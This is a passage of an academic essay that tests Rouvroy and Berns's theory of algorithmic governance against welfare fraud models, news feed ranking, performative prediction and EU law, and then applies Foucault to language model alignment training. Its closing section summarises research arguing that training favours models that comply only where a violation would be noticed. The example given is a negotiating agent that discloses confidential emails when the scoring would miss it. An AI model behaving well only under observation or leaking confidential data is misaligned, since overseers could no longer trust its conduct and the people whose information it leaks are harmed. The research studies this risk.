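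Rouvroy and Berns noted that supporters of profiling recommend it because algorithms are blind to categories such as ethnicity and sex, and so appear to treat the businessman and the cleaning woman equally. They considered this equality only apparent, and Obermeyer's study shows in detail how the appearance arises. But the study also counts against their premise, because the data contained both costs and illnesses, and no correlation in the data could determine which the hospital ought to care about.

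Predicted cost is a standard for ranking patients, and it determined who got a nurse. One might still doubt that it is a norm, because it is not a standard for how patients should live. Normation, as Foucault described it in the army, involves both kinds of standard, because the drill that separates good soldiers from bad ones also sets out what each soldier should do. The health software only ranks patients. Much of the disagreement over the premise comes from using "norm" for both kinds of standard.

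### The label: Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Even when the target is well chosen, a model can learn it only from records that people made. Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped develop to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data and published their analysis in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

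The model turned 315 inputs into a risk score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood and command of Dutch, but also the length of a person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city, and whether they played sport. Some were caseworkers' impressions, for example of a person's ability to convince others. The reporters found that for certain fields the system registered only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Reducing a caseworker's paragraph to a 1 is a clear example of what Rouvroy described in her 2014 talk, published by Rouvroy and Stiegler, as a purification that strips data of context and of their connection to individual lives when they are cleaned.

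The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. Each person's label recorded whether investigators had concluded that the person broke the rules. The data therefore reflects human decisions about whom to investigate, how hard to look, and what to count as a violation. The fitting procedure treats these decisions as the truth and trains the model to reproduce them. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups break the rules, but investigators find 80% of the violations in one group and 40% in the other. The labels will show rates of 8% and 4%, and the model will estimate that people in the first group are twice as risky.

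To see who scored high, the reporters changed individual traits in a profile while keeping the rest the same, and also compared typical profiles. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's score. This does not prove that investigators had been prejudiced against mothers or migrants, because the scores could also reflect real differences in how often people made paperwork mistakes, how the city had selected earlier cases, or the small number of people from some groups in the data. The training data alone cannot separate these explanations. A random sample of investigations would have been much more informative.

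The Rotterdam Court of Audit had already criticised the system in 2021, partly because inputs such as language can stand in for ethnic background, and the city stopped using it that year. Rouvroy and Berns would be right that no official had written a rule against single mothers who spoke little Dutch. The pattern came from the data, but the data consisted partly of officials' earlier applications of a rule, so the model was built on existing norms.

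### The threshold and fairness: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about such failures and tried to avoid them. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, published in June 2025 by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the attempt. The city's Smart Check was meant to flag welfare applications that deserved closer review before the city paid anything. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them. They trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations and used a type whose workings a person can inspect.

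When the city tested it, the model still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others in fitting the model. In doing so, they decided that a pattern in the records should not influence future decisions, so the norm did not simply emerge from the data.

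The correction also required a definition of fairness, and definitions can conflict. A city might want a flag to mean the same thing in every group, which requires equal precision. It might instead want honest people in every group to run the same risk of a wrongful investigation, which requires equal false positive rates. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used an equation that connects the two, where *p* is the share of a group that has committed fraud:

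false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × hit rate

In the imaginary benefits office, a precision of 12%, a hit rate of 60% and a fraud rate of 2% give the false positive rate of 9% already calculated. If its claimants are divided into two groups with fraud rates of 1% and 4%, and precision and hit rate stay the same for both, the false positive rate is 4.4% in the first group and 18.3% in the second. Honest people in the second group are about four times as likely to face an investigation, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

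The office could equalise the false positive rates by using different thresholds, but precision or the hit rate would then differ between the groups. The office cannot equalise all three unless the model is perfect or both groups commit fraud equally often. It has to decide which inequality is worse, using fraud rates that come from its own investigators' labels.

Amsterdam ran a pilot from April to July 2023 on almost 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the city's caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project later that year.

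The Smart Check pilot partly supports both sides of the argument. The city chose its norms openly, and before the pilot it discussed the model with a council representing welfare recipients, which objected to the whole idea. But once new applicants came in, the city could not make the system follow the norm it had chosen. Rouvroy and Berns say that the norms of profiling keep changing with behaviour. Something similar happened to Smart Check, although only the sorting changed, not the city's idea of fairness.

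### The French family benefits agency

France's national family benefits agency, the CNAF, has used risk scores since around 2010 to choose which households to check. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the source code of two older versions and published it in November 2023. According to the group, the agency calculated more than 13 million scores a month, covering households with over 32 million people in total. Having a low income, being unemployed and receiving the minimum income benefit each raised a household's score.

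The agency defended the system by saying that it looked for incorrect payments, most of which come from honest mistakes, rather than for fraud. This target differs from Rotterdam's and helps explain some of the pattern. A household that must declare its income every three months to receive benefits has many more chances to make a mistake than one with a steady salary and a flat-rate child allowance. The model may therefore predict errors quite accurately and still direct most checks at the poor, because lawmakers attached the most complicated conditions to the benefits that poor people need.

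In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the system before the Council of State. They argued that it violated data protection law by processing so much information about so many people, and that it discriminated against people in precarious situations. Their case treats the choice of target and inputs as an administrative decision that a court can review, as it could a written rule.

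### Hidden norms

Rouvroy and Berns, however, never said that the systems arise without human intentions. They write that profiling obscures social norms and makes them as mute as possible because they cannot be translated into digital form. In their account, storing data before anyone knows their use conceals the purposes they will eventually serve, and algorithmic government depoliticises the criteria for access to places, goods and services. They quote the French sociologist Laurent Thévenot on "government by objective", in which authority moves into things, imposes itself in the name of realism and loses its political visibility. On this reading, the norms exist, but people can no longer recognise them as norms.

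Rouvroy said much the same in her interview with the Green European Journal, where she described the new rationality as the optimisation of many "objective functions" that industrial interests determine. An objective function is the formula that the computer maximises or minimises during training. The formula includes the target, so she accepts that somebody chooses what the systems are for.

The reply is good, but it concedes a lot. Rouvroy and Berns claimed that data mining breaks with the conventions Desrosières described, and that claim no longer holds, because data mining has conventions of its own. The complaint also shifts from the technique to the institutions that use it. An unemployment rate can hide its conventions too, if newspapers print the figure and nobody looks up the definition. People can also uncover conventions that have been hidden, as journalists did in Rotterdam. Amsterdam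 published and debated much of its design before using it.

Disclosure has a limit, though, which counts in favour of Rouvroy and Berns. A city can publish its target, labels and threshold on one page, but may still be unable to describe what the model has learned about a particular combination of traits. Rotterdam's model added up the results of 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. Residents could have argued about whether to predict fraud at all, but they could hardly have argued about what the trees jointly implied for a 26-year-old who often emailed the city. This leaves open whether individual applicants can contest such a result.

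In *Algorithmic Reason*, Aradau and Blanke (2022) take a more cautious view than Rouvroy and Berns, whom they list among the writers who see a rupture, in their case the disappearance of reflexive subjects. Aradau and Blanke describe the change as "distinctive, but not radically rupturing". They also refer to critics such as Ruha Benjamin, who stress that algorithms reproduce existing social divisions even when their makers intend to remove them. Algorithmic reason, a phrase whose first mention they trace to Rouvroy, is their name for the rationality that has made algorithms the common answer to very different problems. Its appeal is the promise of more precise knowledge and more efficient decisions.

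One of their examples is a prototype that the charity Save the Children developed with the Boston Consulting Group to predict how large a displacement of people would be and how long it would last. The forecast was meant to help aid workers decide, for instance, whether to bring in water by truck or build a pipeline. National security agencies and advertisers use similar techniques. These users all expect a prediction to settle a difficult choice, but each still has to decide what to predict.

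This account fits the welfare cases better than the idea of government without norms. Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the CNAF differed in their targets and in how much they considered fairness, but all three treated the choice of whom to check as a prediction problem. The account is also harder to refute. Smart Check's failure does not count against it, because the account concerns what the city expected of the model, not whether the model worked. The phrase "distinctive, but not radically rupturing" also leaves open how much has changed, a question to which Rouvroy and Berns risked a definite answer.

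Every system examined here ranks people by a standard that somebody else chose beforehand, so the strong version of the premise, that profiling relates people to one another and to no prior norm, is false. A weaker version is true, because people are usually neither shown the standard nor asked to live up to it. The woman with two of the office's three traits, for example, is subject to the norm that a 5% chance of recorded fraud justifies stopping her money. Nobody has told her about this norm, and knowing it would not give her a rule to obey.

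## Does profiling bypass the people it profiles?

A profile based on somebody's norm can still affect people who never notice the profile. The third premise of Rouvroy and Berns's argument is that whoever uses a profile changes a person's surroundings without appealing to her understanding or will. If they are right, a profile can determine what she pays or sees without changing her idea of who she is. But people who suspect that someone is ranking them tend to form a theory about the ranking, and some act on that theory.

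### What Facebook users knew in 2015

Early research on Facebook's news feed seems to support the premise. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each participant whether a public story shared by an imaginary friend would appear in the participant's own feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out, and thought they missed stories because they scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely. When the researchers showed them everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had displayed, they first reacted with surprise and anger.

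The researchers picked participants to resemble the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income, but 40 people from one area cannot give a reliable national figure, and this one is more than ten years old. The participants' explanations for the gaps matter more here. Many thought their friends had chosen to exclude them. The paper's title quotes one who had concluded that she and a friend were not really close. Facebook's ranking operated without her knowledge, but it still changed how she saw the friendship, and so herself, by leading her to a false explanation.

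Of the 15 participants who knew about the filtering, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. When the researchers wrote to all the participants two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with the feed as before, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. Learning about the ranking changed their conduct, though in a way Facebook would have welcomed.

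Users who know that a ranking exists still have to guess how it works. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, another interview study of 40 Facebook users, recorded ten "folk theories" of the feed, which are informal explanations drawn from experience. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook favoured commercial words. Bucher (2016) argued that such beliefs and feelings help shape the algorithm, since it learns from what users do. If enough teenagers mention trainers to get their posts ranked higher, Facebook's data will show this as an interest in writing about trainers.

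### Hacking's looping effect

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1936–2023) described this kind of feedback, which he called the looping effect, long before news feeds existed. Unlike quarks, people can learn what experts call them and may behave differently as a result, either to live up to the description or to escape it. The description then fits them less well, the experts revise it, and people react to the revision.

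Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality. In his 2006 essay *Making Up People*, he recounted how a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970. Patients at first had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and the stranger symptoms had become part of the diagnosis. In his account, the patients were unhappy people who took up a way of being unhappy that doctors, support groups and television offered them. He did not mean that they were faking.

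This kind of looping is nearly the reverse of what Rouvroy and Berns describe, because the classification works through the patient's view of herself. It requires a name that she can hear and that other people use, whereas people do not publicly identify themselves as members of a numbered segment in a profiling system. Hacking also allowed that a loop can run through the people around someone. Parents and schools treat a severely autistic child differently because of the diagnosis, and the child may change even if he never learns the word. A looping effect therefore does not always show that the classification worked through the person's understanding of himself.

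### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave feedback between a model and the people it scores a mathematical form. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D, whatever model anyone uses. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of people's features and outcomes once an organisation has deployed the model with settings θ. Write ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a person with data Z. The *performative risk* is the average loss among the people as they are after deployment:

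PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice, once in the model and once in the population that the model has helped to produce. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it brings about itself:

θₛ minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, with savings spread evenly between nothing and €10,000. Everyone with at least €4,000 repays, and everyone else defaults. The bank sees only the balance on the day of the application and approves anyone above a threshold. Applicants know the threshold, and anyone who can pass it by borrowing up to €1,000 from relatives for a day does so. The loss is the number of wrong decisions.

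The bank starts at €4,000, which would be perfect if nobody adapted. The 100 people with savings between €3,000 and €4,000 top up their accounts, get the loan and default. In its new data, the bank finds 100 defaulters with a balance of exactly €4,000, so it raises the threshold by a step of €100. Applicants adapt again, and the bank retrains again:

| Threshold in use | Top up and default | Top up and repay | Wrong decisions | Best threshold on the new data |
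|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | €4,100 |
| €4,100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | €4,200 |
| €4,400 | 60 | 40 | 60 | €4,500 |
| €4,500 | 50 | 50 | 50 | €4,500 |
| €5,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | €5,000 |

The process stops at €4,500. Another step would keep out the 50 defaulters who topped up their savings, but also the 50 good customers who did so and ten more whose savings lie just above the threshold. The model is stable, although it makes 50 mistakes. A threshold of €5,000 would make none, but the bank cannot learn this from its own records. A later review of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers because the data at those points never contradict the model. The €5,000 threshold would also force 100 people who would have repaid anyway to borrow from relatives to qualify, and the loss does not count this burden.

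Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable point close to the optimum if the loss is smooth and curves upwards steeply enough to have one clear minimum, and if the population does not react too strongly to small changes in the model. A count of mistakes at a sharp threshold violates these conditions, which is why the imaginary bank can get stuck. They also ran a simulation with real credit records. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants found it hard to change their features, and failed to settle when they found it easy. The applicants' reactions came from a formula, however, so the simulation is not evidence that real people react this way.

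Later work needs fewer assumptions about how people react. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that an organisation can always approach stability if it may draw its model at random from a suitable set. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of models the organisation has to try out on people first. An applicant might not welcome the random draw, because she would have to prepare before the bank had chosen its rule.

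This only partly refutes the premise, because a prediction can change people in two ways. The applicant who borrows from his aunt acts on a belief about the bank's rule. In the opening example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts that a customer may default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default even if she doesn't know that a model exists. The mathematics treats both cases alike, because D(θ) represents only the change in the data. Even the applicant who borrowed from his aunt may think no differently about himself afterwards, whereas Hacking's patients came to see themselves differently.

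### Performative power

The same mathematics offers a way to measure how far an organisation can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by switching to another model:

P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] across all users u

Here z(u) is a person's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm deployed the model f, and dist measures the distance between them. Nobody has to know what the firm wants or how its market works. Any experiment that shows how much one change affected people's data gives a lower bound.

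The bank's performative power can be measured as the average change in applicants' displayed savings, in euros, compared with before it set any threshold. One threshold for everybody makes 100 people top up by €500 on average, which is €50 per applicant. If the bank instead tells each applicant to show €1,000 more than she has, all of them top up by the full amount, and its performative power is €1,000, twenty times as much. Hardt and colleagues likewise found in a theoretical model that personalised decisions increase a firm's power. They also found that competition reduces it, to zero if two firms offer perfect substitutes. For example, if a second bank gives the same loan without looking at balances, applicants have no reason to top up their savings.

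A firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from the data it has. A powerful one can also steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. This is close to Foucault's definition of government as structuring what others can do, and performative power measures it. But the measure doesn't show whether people notice the steering. On a video platform, it counts both a creator who shortens her videos to rank higher and a viewer who watches whatever comes first. To test the premise that profiling bypasses people, researchers would have to separate these cases, for instance by comparing how much users' behaviour changes when the platform alters its ranking and tells only half of them.

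### Canadian visas on Reddit

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort applications for temporary resident visas from abroad. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared what the department disclosed about the model with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They analysed the department's official impact assessment and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council, and collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums, dated June 2021 to September 2025. They used software to group the posts into 42 topics, then closely read the three topics that concerned only these visas, which contained about 5% of the posts.

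The department disclosed a fair amount about the model, a decision tree that it preferred to more complex types because people can follow it. The model sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse an applicant. They see neither the model's rules nor its analysis of the case. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate. Only nine of its 65 questions on risk ask for a long answer, and it gives little detail on which facts about an applicant count or what separates one tier from another. Many of the testing documents are not public.

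Applicants tried to work out the rest together. One poster's friend had applied for a visa to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. He declared C$1,500 for the stay, and the refusal letter said that his finances were insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Others recommended providing proof of property and a letter from an employer granting leave, and not mentioning any wish to immigrate. Applicants also compared waiting times with the official figure. In one thread, that figure had gone from around 210 days to over 390 when someone reported getting an answer after 270. Some asked whether a US visa would speed things up. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once wondered whether another application now would hurt their chances later.

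These applicants look at their savings, marriages and travels as a stranger in an office might, and decide how to present them. According to the premise, profiling makes this unnecessary. The posts are weaker evidence than they first appear, because people whose applications go smoothly have little reason to post, and nobody outside the department can check whether the theories are right. Since officers issue the refusals, applicants were mostly guessing how a whole institution would judge them, of which the model is one part.

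The model's sorting of applicants fits the premise better. When it assigns an applicant to a slower tier, she gets no letter about this and cannot tell whether the model or a backlog is causing the delay. Das and colleagues criticise the department for overlooking how waiting affects people who have planned a wedding or a birth around an answer. They also see a loop like the bank's, in which applicants who guess at the criteria may distort their answers to fit them, officers then check more, and later applicants wait longer.

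### Article 22 and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These are roughly the opportunities for reflection and dispute that Rouvroy and Berns fear people are losing.

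The GDPR's rule on automated decisions left a gap because it covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. When a bank in Germany refuses a loan, it often relies on a score from SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency. SCHUFA could argue that it had only calculated a probability, and the bank could argue that an employee had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

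On 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret has to show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

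Under this standard, the woman who moved and declared her income late could learn that she scored 5.2%, against a threshold of 5%. She could also learn that she would have scored 2.2% if she had declared on time, or 1.6% if she had not moved. She could then declare on time next year, and she could object if her employer had sent the payslip late. She has already moved, but she could still ask why moving house should count against anyone, which is a question about the office's norm and requires no knowledge of statistics.

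These rights help only people who know there was a decision and ask about it. The article would also be hard to apply to a system like Canada's, because the officers who make every refusal do not see the model's analysis or draw on a score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal, policy officer at European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that automation could then become lawful simply because a business model depends on it. Member states seem to have resisted. Their first compromise text dropped the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*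 (2026). EU ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament still had none, so negotiations could not begin, as Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Article 22 therefore remained unamended.

### Counter-conduct

Foucault thought that attempts to guide people also produce attempts to be guided differently, which he called counter-conduct in his lecture of 1 March 1978. His examples came from medieval Christianity, where priests claimed to lead each soul to salvation. Mystics sought God without a priest in between, and some communities chose their own leaders. They still accepted some guidance, but wanted different guides, methods or destinations. In a talk later that year, he described critique as the art of not being governed "like that".

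The media scholar Mercedes Bunz argues that digital calculation obscures the power it exercises on an individual, so where there is power there may no longer be individual resistance. She looks instead to the computer scientist Philip Agre, who wanted technical work itself to become critical, in a practice that starts from a situation rather than a subject.

Her doubt applies to the applicants on Reddit. Das and colleagues found that posters mostly asked how to satisfy the department and seldom disputed its right to refuse them. A person who collects letters from her employer and hides her wish to emigrate is adapting, even if she resents it. Counter-conduct would mean demanding that the department judge visitors in some other way, and a lone applicant who wants to see her daughter has good reason not to do that.

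People who object together have done better. England's pupils got their calculated grades withdrawn within days. In the Netherlands, civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued over SyRI, a government system that combined databases to detect welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague found that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. No claimant had to show that SyRI had flagged her, which she could not have known. Uber drivers have used their right of access to obtain their own data and defend their rights as employees, as *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site Netzpolitik, describes in connection with the planned changes to the GDPR. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, and found that the human involvement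 the company relied on was hardly more than symbolic.

These cases did not end scoring. Dutch cities kept building fraud models after SyRI, and Uber still rates its drivers. But Foucault's mystics did not end religion either, and judging counter-conduct by whether it ends government would misunderstand it. The cases partly answer Bunz. A claimant may well be unable to resist a profile she cannot see, but an organisation can resist on her behalf without first finding her.

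### Which systems bypass people

Profiling bypasses the people it profiles in some systems but not in others, and the type of model has little to do with it. A decision tree sorted the visa applicants, and Rotterdam's caseworkers used 500 decision trees on people who mostly did not know about it. It matters more whether people see a result that they can recognise as a judgement on them and compare with other people's. Most of the Facebook users who discovered the filtering did so by comparing friends. Visa applicants compare letters and dates, and drivers can compare their ratings. The traveller to Pisa discovers her profile as soon as she tries another computer. By contrast, the insurer's customer sees only her own price, and the visa applicant in the slow tier sees only that she is still waiting.

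This is also why one system can bypass some people and not others, as the feed did in 2015, and why it can stop bypassing them when a court orders an explanation or a newspaper publishes the model. Until then, organisations can maintain the condition Rouvroy and Berns describe by keeping results separate and undisclosed.

People can react to a result without understanding it, but to dispute the norm behind it they have to know roughly what that norm is. A false theory about a ranking can change how someone sees herself, as it did with the Facebook user and her friend, and a vague one can lead an applicant to rearrange her savings. Many of the people in these studies had guessed what an institution wanted from them, but were too busy supplying it to ask whether the institution should want it.

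## Is training a language model a form of discipline?

The cases so far involved software that scores people, but some writers now apply Foucault's ideas to the software itself. They focus on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers score, correct and test these models until their answers fit a norm.

### How preference training works

Developers first build a base model, which learns to predict the next word from a vast collection of text, so it may continue an insult as readily as an apology. They then use alignment training to make its answers conform to standards they have chosen. In a common version, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, so it can score answers that nobody has read. Software then adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers that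 determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from the base model. In other versions, a model judges and revises its own answers using written principles.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, quote a formula for the best result this procedure can reach:

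π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives answer *x*, r(x) is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model replying to a low offer accepts 30% of the time, makes a counter-offer 50% of the time and insults the other side 20% of the time. If the rewards are 2, 1 and −1, and β is 1, the trained model accepts 61% of the time, counters 37% and insults 2%. Training makes the insult a tenth as likely, but no finite negative reward would reduce its probability to zero.

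### Where the match with discipline is literal

Normalizing judgement is the closest match. A rater who picks the better of two answers is ranking them, much as a teacher ranks dictations, and developers then use the rankings to correct the model. When developers write the raters' guidelines beforehand, the standard precedes the ranking, which makes this what Foucault calls normation. The examination also matches fairly literally, because developers and outside institutes test models before release and record the results. Observation matches only in part, because computers can record every answer during training, but much of what a model does after release goes unscored.

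Training clearly meets two of the four conditions for discipline, individual records and correction. It doesn't require the other two, that the subject knows the norm and knows it may be observed. A pupil who gets his dictation back has to find his mistakes and write it out again, so the correction works through his own effort. Training software changes a model's weights directly, even if the model has no knowledge of the norm. Foucault called the ability to modify or use things "capacity" and kept "power" for relations between people. By that distinction, adjusting weights is an exercise of capacity, and calling it discipline is an analogy, even if the techniques are similar.

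### Norms and actual behaviour

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with trained versions from the same providers to find out what alignment training changes. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The researchers correlated the probability a model assigned to a decision, such as "accept" or "reject", with what the person had done. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. They still did better about five times as often as the trained models when both received the same plain text, so the format of the prompt does not explain the result.

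The trained models did better in the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history with each other. They also won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-off games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The researchers conclude that training shifts models towards behaviour that people approve of, whereas players in long games bluff and retaliate.

This would fit normation well, but the study uses "normative" in two senses. Raters are supposed to favour cooperation and fairness. For the one-off games, however, the researchers measured closeness to the Nash equilibrium, the game-theory solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, that means betraying the other player, so a model cannot move towards both norms at once. The difference in prediction is well supported, at least for the openly available models in the study, but the explanation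 is less secure.

### Pastoral power

Foucault traced another form of power, which he called pastoral power, to the Christian priest, who cared for each soul as a shepherd cares for each sheep. It depends on confession, because the priest cannot guide a soul without knowing what goes on in it. The believer has a lasting disposition to obey, rather than just following one order at a time.

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), a March preprint, applies this to alignment training. (Iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment.) On this view, a model that checks its answers against written principles is confessing, and a model trained to "want" to be harmless obeys as a matter of character. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, started from sex offenders who learn in therapy to explain exactly why their acts were wrong but remain as likely to reoffend.

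He ran 262 simulations in Japanese and English, in which four AI agents shared a closed institution for seven simulated days. At each turn an agent could speak to the group, whisper to one member or write a private monologue. Fukui measured how often agents chose monologue, counted sexual and protective keywords, put the figures on a common scale, and combined them into two indices:

collective pathology = monologue + sexual words − protective words

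dissociation = monologue + protective words − sexual words

In 141 runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, Fukui varied whether the group knew that a filter was blocking one agent's remarks about sex. Pathology was higher under hidden than under open censorship in seven of eight combinations of model and language. By chance alone, seven or more of the eight would go in this direction 3.5% of the time. But that calculation assumes that the eight results are independent, and they are not, because the four models took part in the same conversations. When Fukui compared hidden censorship with none, only the result for Claude in Japanese remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The groups in that comparison also differed in makeup, since each uncensored group was four copies of one model and the censored groups were mixed.

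The other 121 runs, all with Llama 3.3 70B, are more relevant to confession. Agents received no safety instructions, Meta's standard ones, or the standard ones plus six principles and an order to check every output against them. Average dissociation was between −2.41 and −0.23 without instructions and between +1.23 and +1.72 with the fullest set. With the fullest set, hidden censorship made no detectable difference to dissociation. Fukui infers that the agents had become their own pastors. Ten runs per condition are too few to establish that there was no difference. The agents also had not been told about the censorship, so the result cannot show how they would behave if they knew someone was watching.

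The index is a bigger problem. An agent told to protect people and check itself will probably use more protective words, fewer sexual ones and perhaps more monologue, so simply following the instructions could produce a high score for "dissociation". Fukui built the index after seeing this pattern in the data, and he acknowledges that it needs replication and that other explanations remain possible. His theory is also about training, but he varied only the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers.

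The theory can be judged apart from these measurements. Having a model criticize its own output against written principles resembles confession, but confession was supposed to change how believers understood themselves. Getting a model to write self-criticism does not show that it has a self to understand.

### Alignment as a security apparatus

A second preprint from the same month with the same main title, *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), compares alignment to Foucault's mechanism of security. Developers set a broad range of acceptable behaviour and manage how answers are distributed across it, rather than forbidding particular sentences. Fukui argues that this moves risk from harmful answers that tests detect to group behaviour that tests do not measure.

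He ran 1,584 simulations in which ten agents lived in an institution where the pressure to take part in coercion increased over 15 turns. He varied how many agents received an instruction to refuse harm and protect the vulnerable. In the table, *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

| Runs | Models and languages | Main result | Weakness |
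|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Llama 3.3 70B; English and Japanese | Instructing all ten agents instead of none lowered pathology in English (*g* = −1.84) and raised it in Japanese (*g* = +0.77) | Exploratory, although the abstract calls all four studies preregistered |
| 1,174 | Llama 3.3 70B; 16 languages | Dissociation rose in 15 languages; pathology fell in eight, with no reliable overall change in the other eight | No native speaker reviewed the translations |
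| 180 | Llama 3.3 70B; English and Japanese | Dissociation was highest when agents also had to address individuals by name | The accompanying rise in pathology over the standard instruction could be chance |
| 80 | GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B; English and Japanese | Pathology fell in English, significantly only for GPT-4o-mini; neither model showed the Japanese increase | The instruction did not increase protective language as intended |

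The Japanese reversal therefore appeared only in Llama. Fukui also concedes that the Japanese-speaking agents may have handled the safety instruction badly because it was always in English. The results are still a good reason to test safety instructions in every language in which people will use them.

The simulations do not test Foucault's theory of security, because nobody in them monitors a rate and decides how much harm to tolerate. Evidence for the theory would have to come from developers' practice, such as the failure rates they track and accept before releasing a model. Fukui's interpretation is also hard to refute. He treats conflict in Llama's monologues as a sign of dissociation, but when GPT-4o-mini writes almost no monologue, he suggests that the model has been completely assimilated and the tension has become invisible.

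Foucault's concepts of discipline and security can both apply to the same language model. Training is disciplinary in that it corrects an individual model, while a developer who measures how often the model gives harmful answers is applying security, because the developer is treating those answers as a population.

### The panopticon applied to models

In Bentham's prison, the mere possibility of observation is supposed to produce constant good behaviour. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that alignment training cannot be expected to do this. A shortened version of their argument runs:

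1. Alignment training shapes a model only through rewards for behaviour that somebody or something scores.
2. A reward can represent a norm only as a price for breaking it, and a large enough gain can outweigh a price.
3. Training charges the price only where the scoring picks up a violation.
4. Therefore training charges the same price, namely nothing, to a model that always complies and to one that complies only where a violation would be noticed.
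5. Training also rewards success at tasks, and sometimes only an unnoticed violation brings success.
6. Therefore training favours the model that complies only where a violation would be noticed.

Their example is an agent that negotiates by email and must not disclose confidential messages. If disclosing a message would close the deal and the scoring would miss the disclosure, an agent that discloses it earns more reward than one that doesn't.

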